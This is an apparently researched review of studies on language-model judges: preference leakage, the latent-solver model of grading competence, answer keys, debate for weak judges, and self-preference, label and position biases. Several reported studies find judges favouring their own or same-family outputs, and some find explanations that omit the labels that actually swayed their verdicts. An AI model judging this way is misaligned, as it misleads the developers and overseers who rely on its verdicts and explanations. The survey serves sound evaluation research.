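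Averaged over two benchmarks, the preference leakage score for students of GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% when the students were Mistral models and 27.9% when they were Qwen models. For students of Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, they were close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. Preference leakage was therefore large only in the two pairs that included Gemini. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama judge outputs similarly, in which case neither would be likely to favour its own student much over the other's.

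The effect weakened as the judge and the writer of the training data became less closely related. Li and colleagues measured this with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| How the judge is related to the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer is itself a student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
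| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row shows that the preference remained almost as strong when one student wrote the training data for another. The preference also depended on the training method. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of the student's own answers instead of writing answers for it to imitate. The preference disappeared when the student only saw a few of a teacher's answers as examples in its prompt. It rose steadily with the share of the training data that came from the teacher, with no clear safe level.

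The judges' preference for their own students did not seem to depend on recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, they did little better than chance, and sometimes worse. Yet a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students' answers did differ in consistent ways. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. This supports the idea that style accounted for much of the preference, although the rewriting may have changed other things as well.

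The leakage score shows that two judges disagree in favour of their own students, but not which judge is right. A smaller test compared GPT-4's choices with human preferences in contests where one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as the chatbot Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student's answer more often than the rival's, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 percentage points. Judges can also favour models from their own family that weren't trained on their outputs, but preference leakage is harder to trace because most developers don't disclose which models wrote their training data.

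## Can a language model grade answers it could not have produced?

Judges often grade without an answer key. Developers want to test their newest models on hard questions, and for many of those nobody has written down a correct answer. The judge may then be grading answers to questions it can't answer itself.

Chen, Wei and colleagues argue in *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) that such a judge can rely only on its own ability to solve the problem. In their latent-solver model, the judge in effect works out its own answer and accepts the system's answer if the two match, so its ability to solve the problem limits how well it can grade.

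### The latent-solver model

Suppose each question has k possible answers, only one of which is right. The judge's own answer is right with probability c, which Chen and colleagues call its competence. The judge's answer doesn't depend on the answer it is grading, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers.

The judge accepts a correct answer whenever it solves the question, so it accepts a share c of the correct answers. It accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. It is wrong with probability 1 − c and then picks that particular wrong answer with probability 1 ÷ (k − 1), so its false acceptance rate is (1 − c) ÷ (k − 1).

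Chen and colleagues measure the judge by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect grading gives 1. If the judge only accepts or rejects, the correct answer wins when the judge accepts it and rejects the wrong one, and the two tie when it treats both alike. The AUC then works out as half of 1 plus the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted:

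AUC = ½ × [1 + c − (1 − c) ÷ (k − 1)] = ½ + (ck − 1) ÷ (2(k − 1))

On questions with four options, a judge that solves 25% does no better than guessing, and its AUC is 0.50. A judge that solves 70% accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.80. If those rates are the same for two systems, the judge keeps 60% of the true gap between them, the same share as the evaluator that shrank a 10-point lead to 6. When answers are free text, the number of possible answers, k, is practically unlimited, and two solvers rarely make the same mistake by chance. The AUC then approaches (1 + c) ÷ 2, where c is the share of questions the judge solves. For the judge that solves 70%, that is 0.85.

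Real models make correlated mistakes. If the judge and the system learned from similar data, both may choose the same wrong option, and the judge will accept more wrong answers than the formula predicts. A judge that solves 40% of four-option questions would have an AUC of 0.60 if its mistakes were independent of the system's. If its own answer also matches 40% of the system's wrong answers, its AUC is 0.50, which is no better than chance. Scoring above the guessing rate is therefore necessary for a judge to be useful, but not sufficient.

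Using a judge from a different company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors on RewardBench, a set of response pairs. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

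Question difficulty can push the measured AUC in the opposite direction. Suppose half the questions are easy and the system gets 90% of them right, while it gets 30% of the hard half right. A judge that accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one will accept 75% of the correct answers and 12.5% of the wrong ones. Its AUC is 0.81, even without reading any answers. Collecting several answers to each question and comparing correct and wrong answers only within the same question corrects for this, and this judge would then score 0.5.

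### How the prediction fared

Chen and colleagues tested the model on Claude Haiku's answers to research-level maths questions, factual questions and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The judges were Claude Sonnet and Haiku itself. The researchers measured each judge's competence by having it answer the questions on its own.

| Questions | Judge | Options | Share the judge solved | Highest AUC predicted | AUC measured |
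|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research maths | Sonnet | 5 | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual | Sonnet | Free text | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual | Haiku | Free text | 63.3% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sonnet | 4 | 62.6% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Haiku | 4 | 54.0% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The measured value stayed under the limit in four of the five cases. For the maths and factual questions, it was calculated by comparing only answers to the same question. Without this correction, Sonnet's AUC on the factual questions was 0.86, which would have exceeded the limit. Chen and colleagues could not make the correction for GPQA-Diamond, which had only one answer per question, so question difficulty may explain why Haiku exceeded its limit there. They also suggest that Haiku may solve more questions when it can see someone else's working than when it starts without any.

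Both explanations are plausible, but they make the model hard to refute, because difficulty or hidden competence can explain a value above the limit and shared errors can explain one far below it. The results did support the model's one clearly refutable prediction, that a judge which can barely solve the questions will grade no better than chance. Four judges from other developers solved between 8% and 21% of the maths questions, and their AUCs ranged from 0.31 to 0.57. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-flash, had an AUC of 0.31 on maths, where it solved 8% of the questions, and 0.76 on GPQA-Diamond, where it solved 73%.

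Anyone applying this test should be careful with published benchmark scores. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 84.0% when the researchers excluded questions on which it ran out of room before answering. It was 62.6% when they counted those as failures, and 54.7% on similar but newer questions that it was less likely to have seen in training.

### Grading solar-cell answers with and without a key

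In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured how much an answer key helps a judge grade questions that it could hardly answer from memory. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells and computed every answer from a database of 45,441 experimental devices. Some questions asked for one figure from one paper, while others asked for a list, a maximum, a count, a median, a comparison of two materials or a trend over several years.

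Six systems answered all the questions, and 20.4% of their 4,530 answers were correct. All six used the same model, Qwen3-14B, but gave it different information. The model got 4.2% right with no documents. Four systems that retrieved passages from papers got between 13.6% and 19.6% right. The best system could also query the database in SQL, and got 52.6% right.

Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, then judged the answers under three conditions. In the first, the judge had the correct answer and a rule for how close an answer had to be to the correct one. In the second, it had the passages the system had retrieved, plus any database queries and their results. In the third, it had only the question and the answer being judged. The table gives each judge's agreement with the computed answers, as Cohen's kappa, and its error rates.

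| Judge | Information | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Reported accuracy (true: 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
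| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

The answer key mattered more than the choice of judge. With the key, even the smallest judge had a higher kappa than Opus had without it. The retrieved passages hardly helped Opus, because eight passages aren't enough to determine a median taken over hundreds of papers. With those passages, Opus reported almost exactly the right overall accuracy, but only because its false acceptances and false rejections cancelled out.

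Without the key, Opus accepted 46.6% of the SQL system's wrong answers, compared with 6 to 11% of the text-retrieval systems' wrong answers. It therefore put the SQL system's accuracy at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. A precise figure from a database looks authoritative even when the query behind it was wrong. When Opus could read the queries, it caught some faults, such as a mean used in place of a median, or a filter that mixed two kinds of tin-based cell. It still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.8% when it had the key.

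This leniency favoured the best system, so that system still ranked first. Opus ordered all 15 pairs of systems correctly with the key and 13 without it. Without the key, the small judges did about as well as guessing, with Qwen3-14B ordering 8 pairs correctly and Qwen3-8B ordering 9. Both ranked the system with no documents first. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%, so they must have put its accuracy at no less than 65% and 87%, respectively. Its actual accuracy was 4.2%.

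Shared errors may be part of the reason. The system with no documents answered from Qwen3-14B's memory, and a judge from the same family would probably accept the same invented figures. Han and colleagues did not test this. Every answer in the study came from Qwen3-14B, so the results might differ for other model families.

Opus's results without the key varied greatly with the type of question. On comparisons and trends, its kappa was at most 0.09 without the key and at least 0.90 with it. The latent-solver model predicts this collapse, since nobody could work out such an answer from the question alone. More surprisingly, Opus also accepted 35.0% of wrong answers to questions about a single paper, and 30.0% when it had the retrieved passages. Papers on solar cells report many devices, and a system can easily quote the efficiency of a control cell instead of the best one.

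The answer key helped partly by clarifying what the question meant. Without it, a judge had to guess, for example, whether a record efficiency could come from a cell tested under indoor light and how much rounding to allow. The experiment can't separate this benefit from that of knowing the correct number.

### What judges score now on questions they can mostly solve

Without an answer key, the leading judges do much better on questions they can answer themselves. The usual test is *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), which contains 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one right and one wrong, so style was little help in telling them apart. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and failed a pair if its verdicts conflicted. GPT-4o scored 56.6% as a judge, and the best model tested,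 OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 80.9%.

Those scores are now out of date. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6 when they reasoned first. GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%. The new scores are somewhat easier to achieve because Subramanian combined the verdicts from the two orders instead of marking a judge wrong when they disagreed.

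A high score on one benchmark doesn't carry over to every task, as Opus 5.5's trouble with solar cells shows. *Reliability without Validity* found that some of its 21 judges moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks.

A judge's time to reason can matter more than its size, which fits the idea that a judge has to solve the problem. Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 65.6% on JudgeBench when it answered at once and 84.0% when it could first write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning. The higher score matched that of GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but each verdict took about two minutes on a laptop.

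Tan and colleagues compared solving with judging and found that GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. A judge that made full use of its solutions should have scored higher at judging than at solving, so the near match supports the latent-solver model less than it seems to. GPT-4o would have scored about 66% if it had judged correctly whenever it could solve the question and otherwise guessed at random for each order of the answers.

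The results also differ between subjects, which the averages don't show. On maths, GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the questions but judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly. On programming, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the questions but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. A slip in a calculation is visible on the page, whereas a bug may appear only when the program runs on an unusual input.

JudgeBench also gives some of the clearest evidence of shared errors. When Tan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the pairs instead of GPT-4o, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. The scores of four other judges fell by only 1 to 7 points, so the new pairs were much harder for the model that wrote them than for the others.

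### Borrowing a stronger model's answer

A stronger model, rather than a human, can write the answer key for a weak judge. Subramanian tested 14 decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing their reasoning. On their own, they scored between 66.6% and 84.6% on JudgeBench. GPT-5.6 then wrote one short reference answer per question, and the decision models only had to check whether each response's final answer agreed with it. With these reference answers, 11 of the 14 scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about as well as GPT-5.6 itself.

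Grading against a reference answer is also cheap when many answers share one question. For 16 answers, generating one reference with GPT-5.6 and making 16 calls to a decision model called Jev cost half a cent in total. Having GPT-5.6 reason about the answers instead cost about eight cents and was no more accurate.

Grading then depends on the competence of the reference's author rather than the judge's. If GPT-5.6 gets a question wrong, every judge that relies on its reference will reject the correct answers. A reference can also make a judge overlook other qualities of a response. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, the reference raised the score of the weakest decision model from 57.3% to 68.5% but lowered that of the strongest from 87.0% to 81.8%. Which response is best there probably often depends on more than the final answer.

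Answer keys work best when each question has one short answer. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a GPT-5 judge given the correct answers to exam questions agreed with a rule-based program on 99.31% of 70,431 responses. The correct answers were all whole numbers, and the comparison left out the quarter of responses in which the program couldn't find a final answer.

A reference answer can mislead a judge when a question has several correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges given only a reference answer gave low scores to correct answers that the reference omitted. Averaging several judges can't remove this error, because they all share it. *AgentJudgeBench*, a test on 3,808 tasks that require a model to call software tools, likewise found that supplying the correct solution sometimes made judges less accurate.

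### When checking is easier than solving

Checking an answer can take much less skill than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, even if they could not have found the factors. Similarly, a judge may only need to check the units of a result, test an extreme case or follow one step of a proof. Chen and colleagues accept this and limit their model to questions with a single answer, where the judge has no rubric or outside evidence.

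A rubric lists what a good answer must contain, so the judge doesn't have to work that out itself. In *AgentJudgeBench*, rubrics improved judges by up to 6.5 percentage points. This gain is useful but modest, since all the judges, large and small, levelled off at 77 to 82% accuracy on the hard tasks when they weren't given the correct solution.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, come close to testing this question directly. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in good responses, for example by reversing a condition or dropping a vital detail. A small model then revised each response twice, once with a simulated user's feedback about the error and once without. When only the revision with feedback fixed the error, Gemini 3 Flash had to pick the better revision. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time if it could fix the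 error unaided, and 72.2% of the time if it too needed the feedback. So it could often recognise a correction that it could not have made alone, but less reliably than one it could have made.

That weakness reversed a comparison. When Gemini 3 Flash revised the responses itself, it fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. Yet a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the revisions made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and those made with it in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Some of those preferences may have been fair, because both revisions had usually fixed the error. But in the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time.

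### Debate as help for a weak judge

A second model can do some of the checking for a weak judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran debates in which a strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also made this decision from the proposer's argument alone. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which a program could mark.

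Debate helped in three of the five pairings of strong models with weak judges, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions. The judges in two of those pairings, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, could solve only 12.5% and 28.8% of the logic puzzles themselves. Most of the gain came from judges catching more wrong solutions, often because the critic pointed to a specific input or grid on which the solution failed. A single critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

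In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges largely stopped checking for themselves. For one judge, gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts in which it did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but both conditions are easy to test before relying on debate.

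They also found that every strong model was more accurate at verifying solutions (76 to 91%) than at producing them (60 to 74%). This is weaker evidence than it looks that checking is easier than solving, because a judge could achieve similar results just by re-solving each problem. If it solved 60% of the problems correctly, it would accept 60% of the correct solutions and reject nearly all the wrong ones. If 60% of the solutions were correct, about 76% of its verdicts would be right.

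### Misjudging problems that the judge can solve

The latent-solver model also overestimates judges, because it assumes that a judge that can solve a problem will use that ability when grading. Sun and colleagues, who measured how often judges fail on problems they can solve, give an example from school maths. The point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point that must lie on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the answer is 10. Qwen2.5-7B got 10 when it solved the problem itself, but as a judge it faulted the correct solution and chose one that reached 4.

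Training can narrow this gap, but rewarding a model only for solving problems does not. Qwen2.5-7B misjudged answers to 37.3% of the problems it could solve. That share fell to 30.4% when Sun and colleagues rewarded the model for correct verdicts, and to 21.1% when they also rewarded it for solving the problem correctly before giving a verdict. It rose to 44.5% when they rewarded only the solving.

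A judge that knows the right answer may still misjudge partial credit. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four models to mark 224 exam answers by high-school students. Models like these solve school maths almost perfectly, and the four also had the reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, still differed from the expert's mark by two points or more on 26% of the answers, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.2, did so on 49%. A second human marker, who checked 50 of the answers, never differed from the expert by that much.

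The same judges were more accurate when they graded solutions to the same problems by language models imitating students. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 12.8% of these solutions, compared with 28.7% of real students' solutions. A test that used only model-written solutions would have made these judges look much better at marking students' work than they were. In the 64 cases where Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on a real student's solution, the most common fault was misjudging how serious an error was, often by giving credit for reasoning that wasn't there.

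## Which biases of language-model judges favour one system over another?

A judge that often picks answers from its own model family may be biased, or those answers may be better. Win rates can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have to hold the quality of the answers fixed and change only their relationship to the judge.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family, using four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Models from each family answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own answers, so the experiment did not measure self-preference.

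### Comparing judges, not candidates

For each combination of judge and candidate family, the researchers calculated the judge's support, which is the share of contests the candidate won. A contest counted as half a win if the judge named a different winner when the answers swapped places. Four judges and four candidates give a matrix of 16 numbers. Two ways of looking for bias in this matrix give very different results.

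| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference between judges | Lead over the other candidates under its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

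The last column compares candidates under one judge, so it mixes the judge's bias with differences in the candidates' quality. The Qwen judge looks heavily biased in that column and the Yi judge looks neutral, but the other judges also gave Qwen the most support and Yi the least.

A judge's support for a candidate can be written as 50% + b + g, where b is the candidate's general strength and g is the extra support it gets from that particular judge. With four families, comparing candidates under one judge gives 4/3 × (b + g), which still includes the candidate's strength. Comparing judges on one candidate cancels b and leaves 4/3 × g.

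The first measure correlated at 0.95 with the families' strength, as estimated from all their wins and losses, and the second at −0.24. Four families are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the algebra doesn't depend on them.

All four model families gained when the judge came from the same family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The average gain was 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). As a rough comparison, the median gap between neighbouring systems in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public chatbot ranking, was 1.1 points.

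Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family because they detect real strengths that other judges miss. The test used 248 comparisons on which two human annotators agreed. If same-family answers won because they were better, controlling for the human verdict should have weakened the link between family and support, but its coefficient hardly changed, from 0.370 to 0.382. The annotators had agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs they saw, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

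A more likely explanation is that judges favour text they find predictable. The researchers measured the probability that each judge assigned to the words of each answer. The typical probability per token was about 50% for answers from models in the judge's own family and 25% for answers from other models. Adding this probability to the statistical model reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing.

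Differences in the judges' skill could also produce some of these gains. A judge that can't tell answers apart gives every family about 50%. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7%, so Yi's whole gain could come from a judge that was worse than the others at noticing Yi's weaker answers. A difference in skill can't fully explain Gemma's gain, because the Gemma judge put Gemma above 50% while the other judges put it below.

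### Larger effects in newer models

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which. All eight judges favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did.

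GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own answers the most, ranking them 2.94 positions higher than the other judges did. Its win rates imply that it ranked them at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. A developer who used only this judge would have rated GPT-5.6 Sol far higher than the other judges did.

Using win rates to measure self-preference would have identified the wrong judges as biased. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors', but the other judges also placed them about second on average. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of its competitors', but still 0.73 positions higher than the other judges did. Trouble telling good answers from weak ones could explain Qwen's result, since it would move weak answers towards the middle of the ranking, but it can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top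 when the other judges placed them in the middle.

Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so the study doesn't show which judges were right.

### Two sceptical results

Earlier experiments often measured self-preference by counting how often a judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that judges tend to grade worse on questions they can't answer, so a judge that chose its own wrong answer might have chosen another model's wrong answer too.

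They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how much this changed the judge's probability of voting for the wrong answer. On maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a 32.9% probability of voting for its own wrong answers and 37.6% for other models' wrong answers, so it had no self-preference, although the older method would have reported a lot. For Qwen2.5-72B, the probabilities were 54.1% and 34.1%, a real preference of 20 percentage points. This result is based on only 20 problems.

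Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the older method, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The average understates the bias that remains in some models, because it includes models that rated themselves lower than others. For Qwen2.5-72B, the control explained only 60 to 69% of the apparent self-preference on tests of maths, programming and general knowledge. On the general-knowledge test, 7 of 11 models still significantly favoured themselves.

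Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used text that none of the models being tested had written. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 pre-written sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale. Their choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

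Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

That figure excludes two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. With them included, the same analysis found a self-preference of 0.18 points. A different analysis, which let the effect vary between judges, found no significant average preference even with all ten judges, but large differences between them. Some may favour their own selections and others may disfavour them.

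### How far the definitions explain the conflict

Chae and colleagues defined self-preference much as Awuni and colleagues defined same-family preference, as extra support after accounting for the judge and the candidate. The main difference was what the judges rated. The preference shrank when every model used the same sentences, as it should if judges favour predictable wording. Chae and colleagues see this result as evidence against familiarity, because each model's selections should still have been familiar to it. But the experiment tested only a model's familiarity with its usual choices, not its familiarity with its own phrasing.

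The conflict with Roytburg and colleagues is smaller than their figure of 89.6% suggests. Their control removed that percentage of an older measure, whereas the 6.7 points found by Awuni and colleagues remained after a control. The effects that remained in the two studies are often of similar size. On open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, Roytburg and colleagues still found preferences of 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 22.9 for Gemma 2 9B.

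Self-preference evidently varies with the judge and the task, not just with how it is defined, so one average can't describe it. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones.

### Labels that name the author

Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had supposedly made each selection. They paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally and labelled each one both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the other label, and whether the label was true made almost no difference.

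All ten judges gave work higher scores when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered those of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. When the judges rated 90 research proposals, the "own" label again raised scores for overall quality and novelty, but it lowered scores for feasibility.

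In the medical study, by contrast, showing the models' names reduced self-preference slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. The other experiment explicitly told a judge that the work was its own, whereas the medical study attached names such as "GPT-5.6 Sol", which a judge may not connect with itself. The medical judges could also already respond to each model's writing, so the names may have added less information. Neither study tested these explanations, but the medical result shows that most self-preference remains when names are hidden.

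Other labels affect verdicts too. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) gave six older judges pairs of texts with invented labels, then swapped the labels. The judges tended to favour texts labelled as written by a human over those labelled as written by a language model, and favoured texts labelled as written by an expert most of all. They also preferred texts dated 2025 to texts dated 1950. Swapping the dates on factual answers changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points.

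None of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the dates. Across all six judges, at most 2% of explanations mentioned whether a human or a model had supposedly written the text. A tester who reads a judge's explanations is therefore unlikely to discover this bias.

### Rubrics with objective answers

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether 12 judges favour their own outputs even when they only have to check simple facts, such as whether an answer contains a comma. The tasks were ones that a program could also check. For each judge, the paper divided the false acceptance rate on the judge's own outputs by the rate on outputs from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

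On simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of the results were statistically significant. On programming problems, where judges had to decide whether code would pass a test, eight judges had ratios significantly above 1. Six of those ratios ranged from about 1.2 to 2.2. The other two were 6.0 for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 20.2 for GPT-5.

GPT-5's ratio would affect most scores less than readers might expect, because its verdicts were 97% accurate and it rarely accepted other models' failures. Strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues also compared outputs of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups and was zero in the easiest. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explained much of that judge's apparent preference.

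The judges also evaluated medical conversations, with the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated its own outputs by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on its own outputs than on others'. In the instruction-following experiment, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they used rubrics.

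### Judges that share a system's mistakes

A judge can also favour a system from another family if the two think alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this by how often two models chose the same option on multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong option. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

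similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers are independent, both will be right on 25% of the questions and both will choose the same wrong option on about 8%, so they will agree on about 33% by chance. If they agree on 60%, their similarity is 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

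Nine judges then scored other models' free-text answers to the same questions, without an answer key. Models more similar to the judge scored higher, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. They deserved part of this advantage, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

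In one case the bias reversed a comparison. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

The cause may simply be that a judge accepts mistakes it would have made itself, as the latent-solver model predicts. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, so excluding the judge's own family may not be enough to make a comparison fair.

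### When the order of the answers matters

Biases that come from a system's model family, or from mistakes it shares with the judge, affect that system across questions. Whether position bias favours one system depends on how the tester orders the two answers.

Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 70% of contests. A judge follows people's preferences in a random half of the contests and picks the first answer in the other half. If A always comes first, it wins 85% of the time. If A always comes second, it wins only 35% and looks worse than B. If the order is random, A wins 60%, so the position bias only shrinks its lead and adds noise.

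In the panel of four open-model families, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. The Qwen judge changed 42.1% of its verdicts and the Gemma judge 78.8%. Ordinary inconsistency can't explain Gemma's rate, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time will contradict itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. A judge that picks the first answer with probability q, whatever the content, will name different winners with probability q² + (1 − q)², which can exceed 50%. Gemma's rate fits a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time.

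*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference, every judge scored within 0.04 of 0. The contrast with the open panel is partly due to the test, which showed the judges two identical answers, so they could easily declare a tie. When Soumik swapped the order of real answers on MT-Bench and counted contradictory verdicts as ties, the share of ties rose by about 8 to 17 percentage points. Order therefore did affect these judges, but much less than it affected the open panel.

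Position bias also depends heavily on the choice of judge. *Reliability without Validity* audited 21 judges and found that the first answer's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The most advanced models and those that reasoned before answering generally had less position bias.

Newer models can still have a strong position bias, and it doesn't always favour the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 cases in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on two summaries changed when their order was swapped. The judge picked the summary shown second both times in 794 cases and the one shown first both times in only one.

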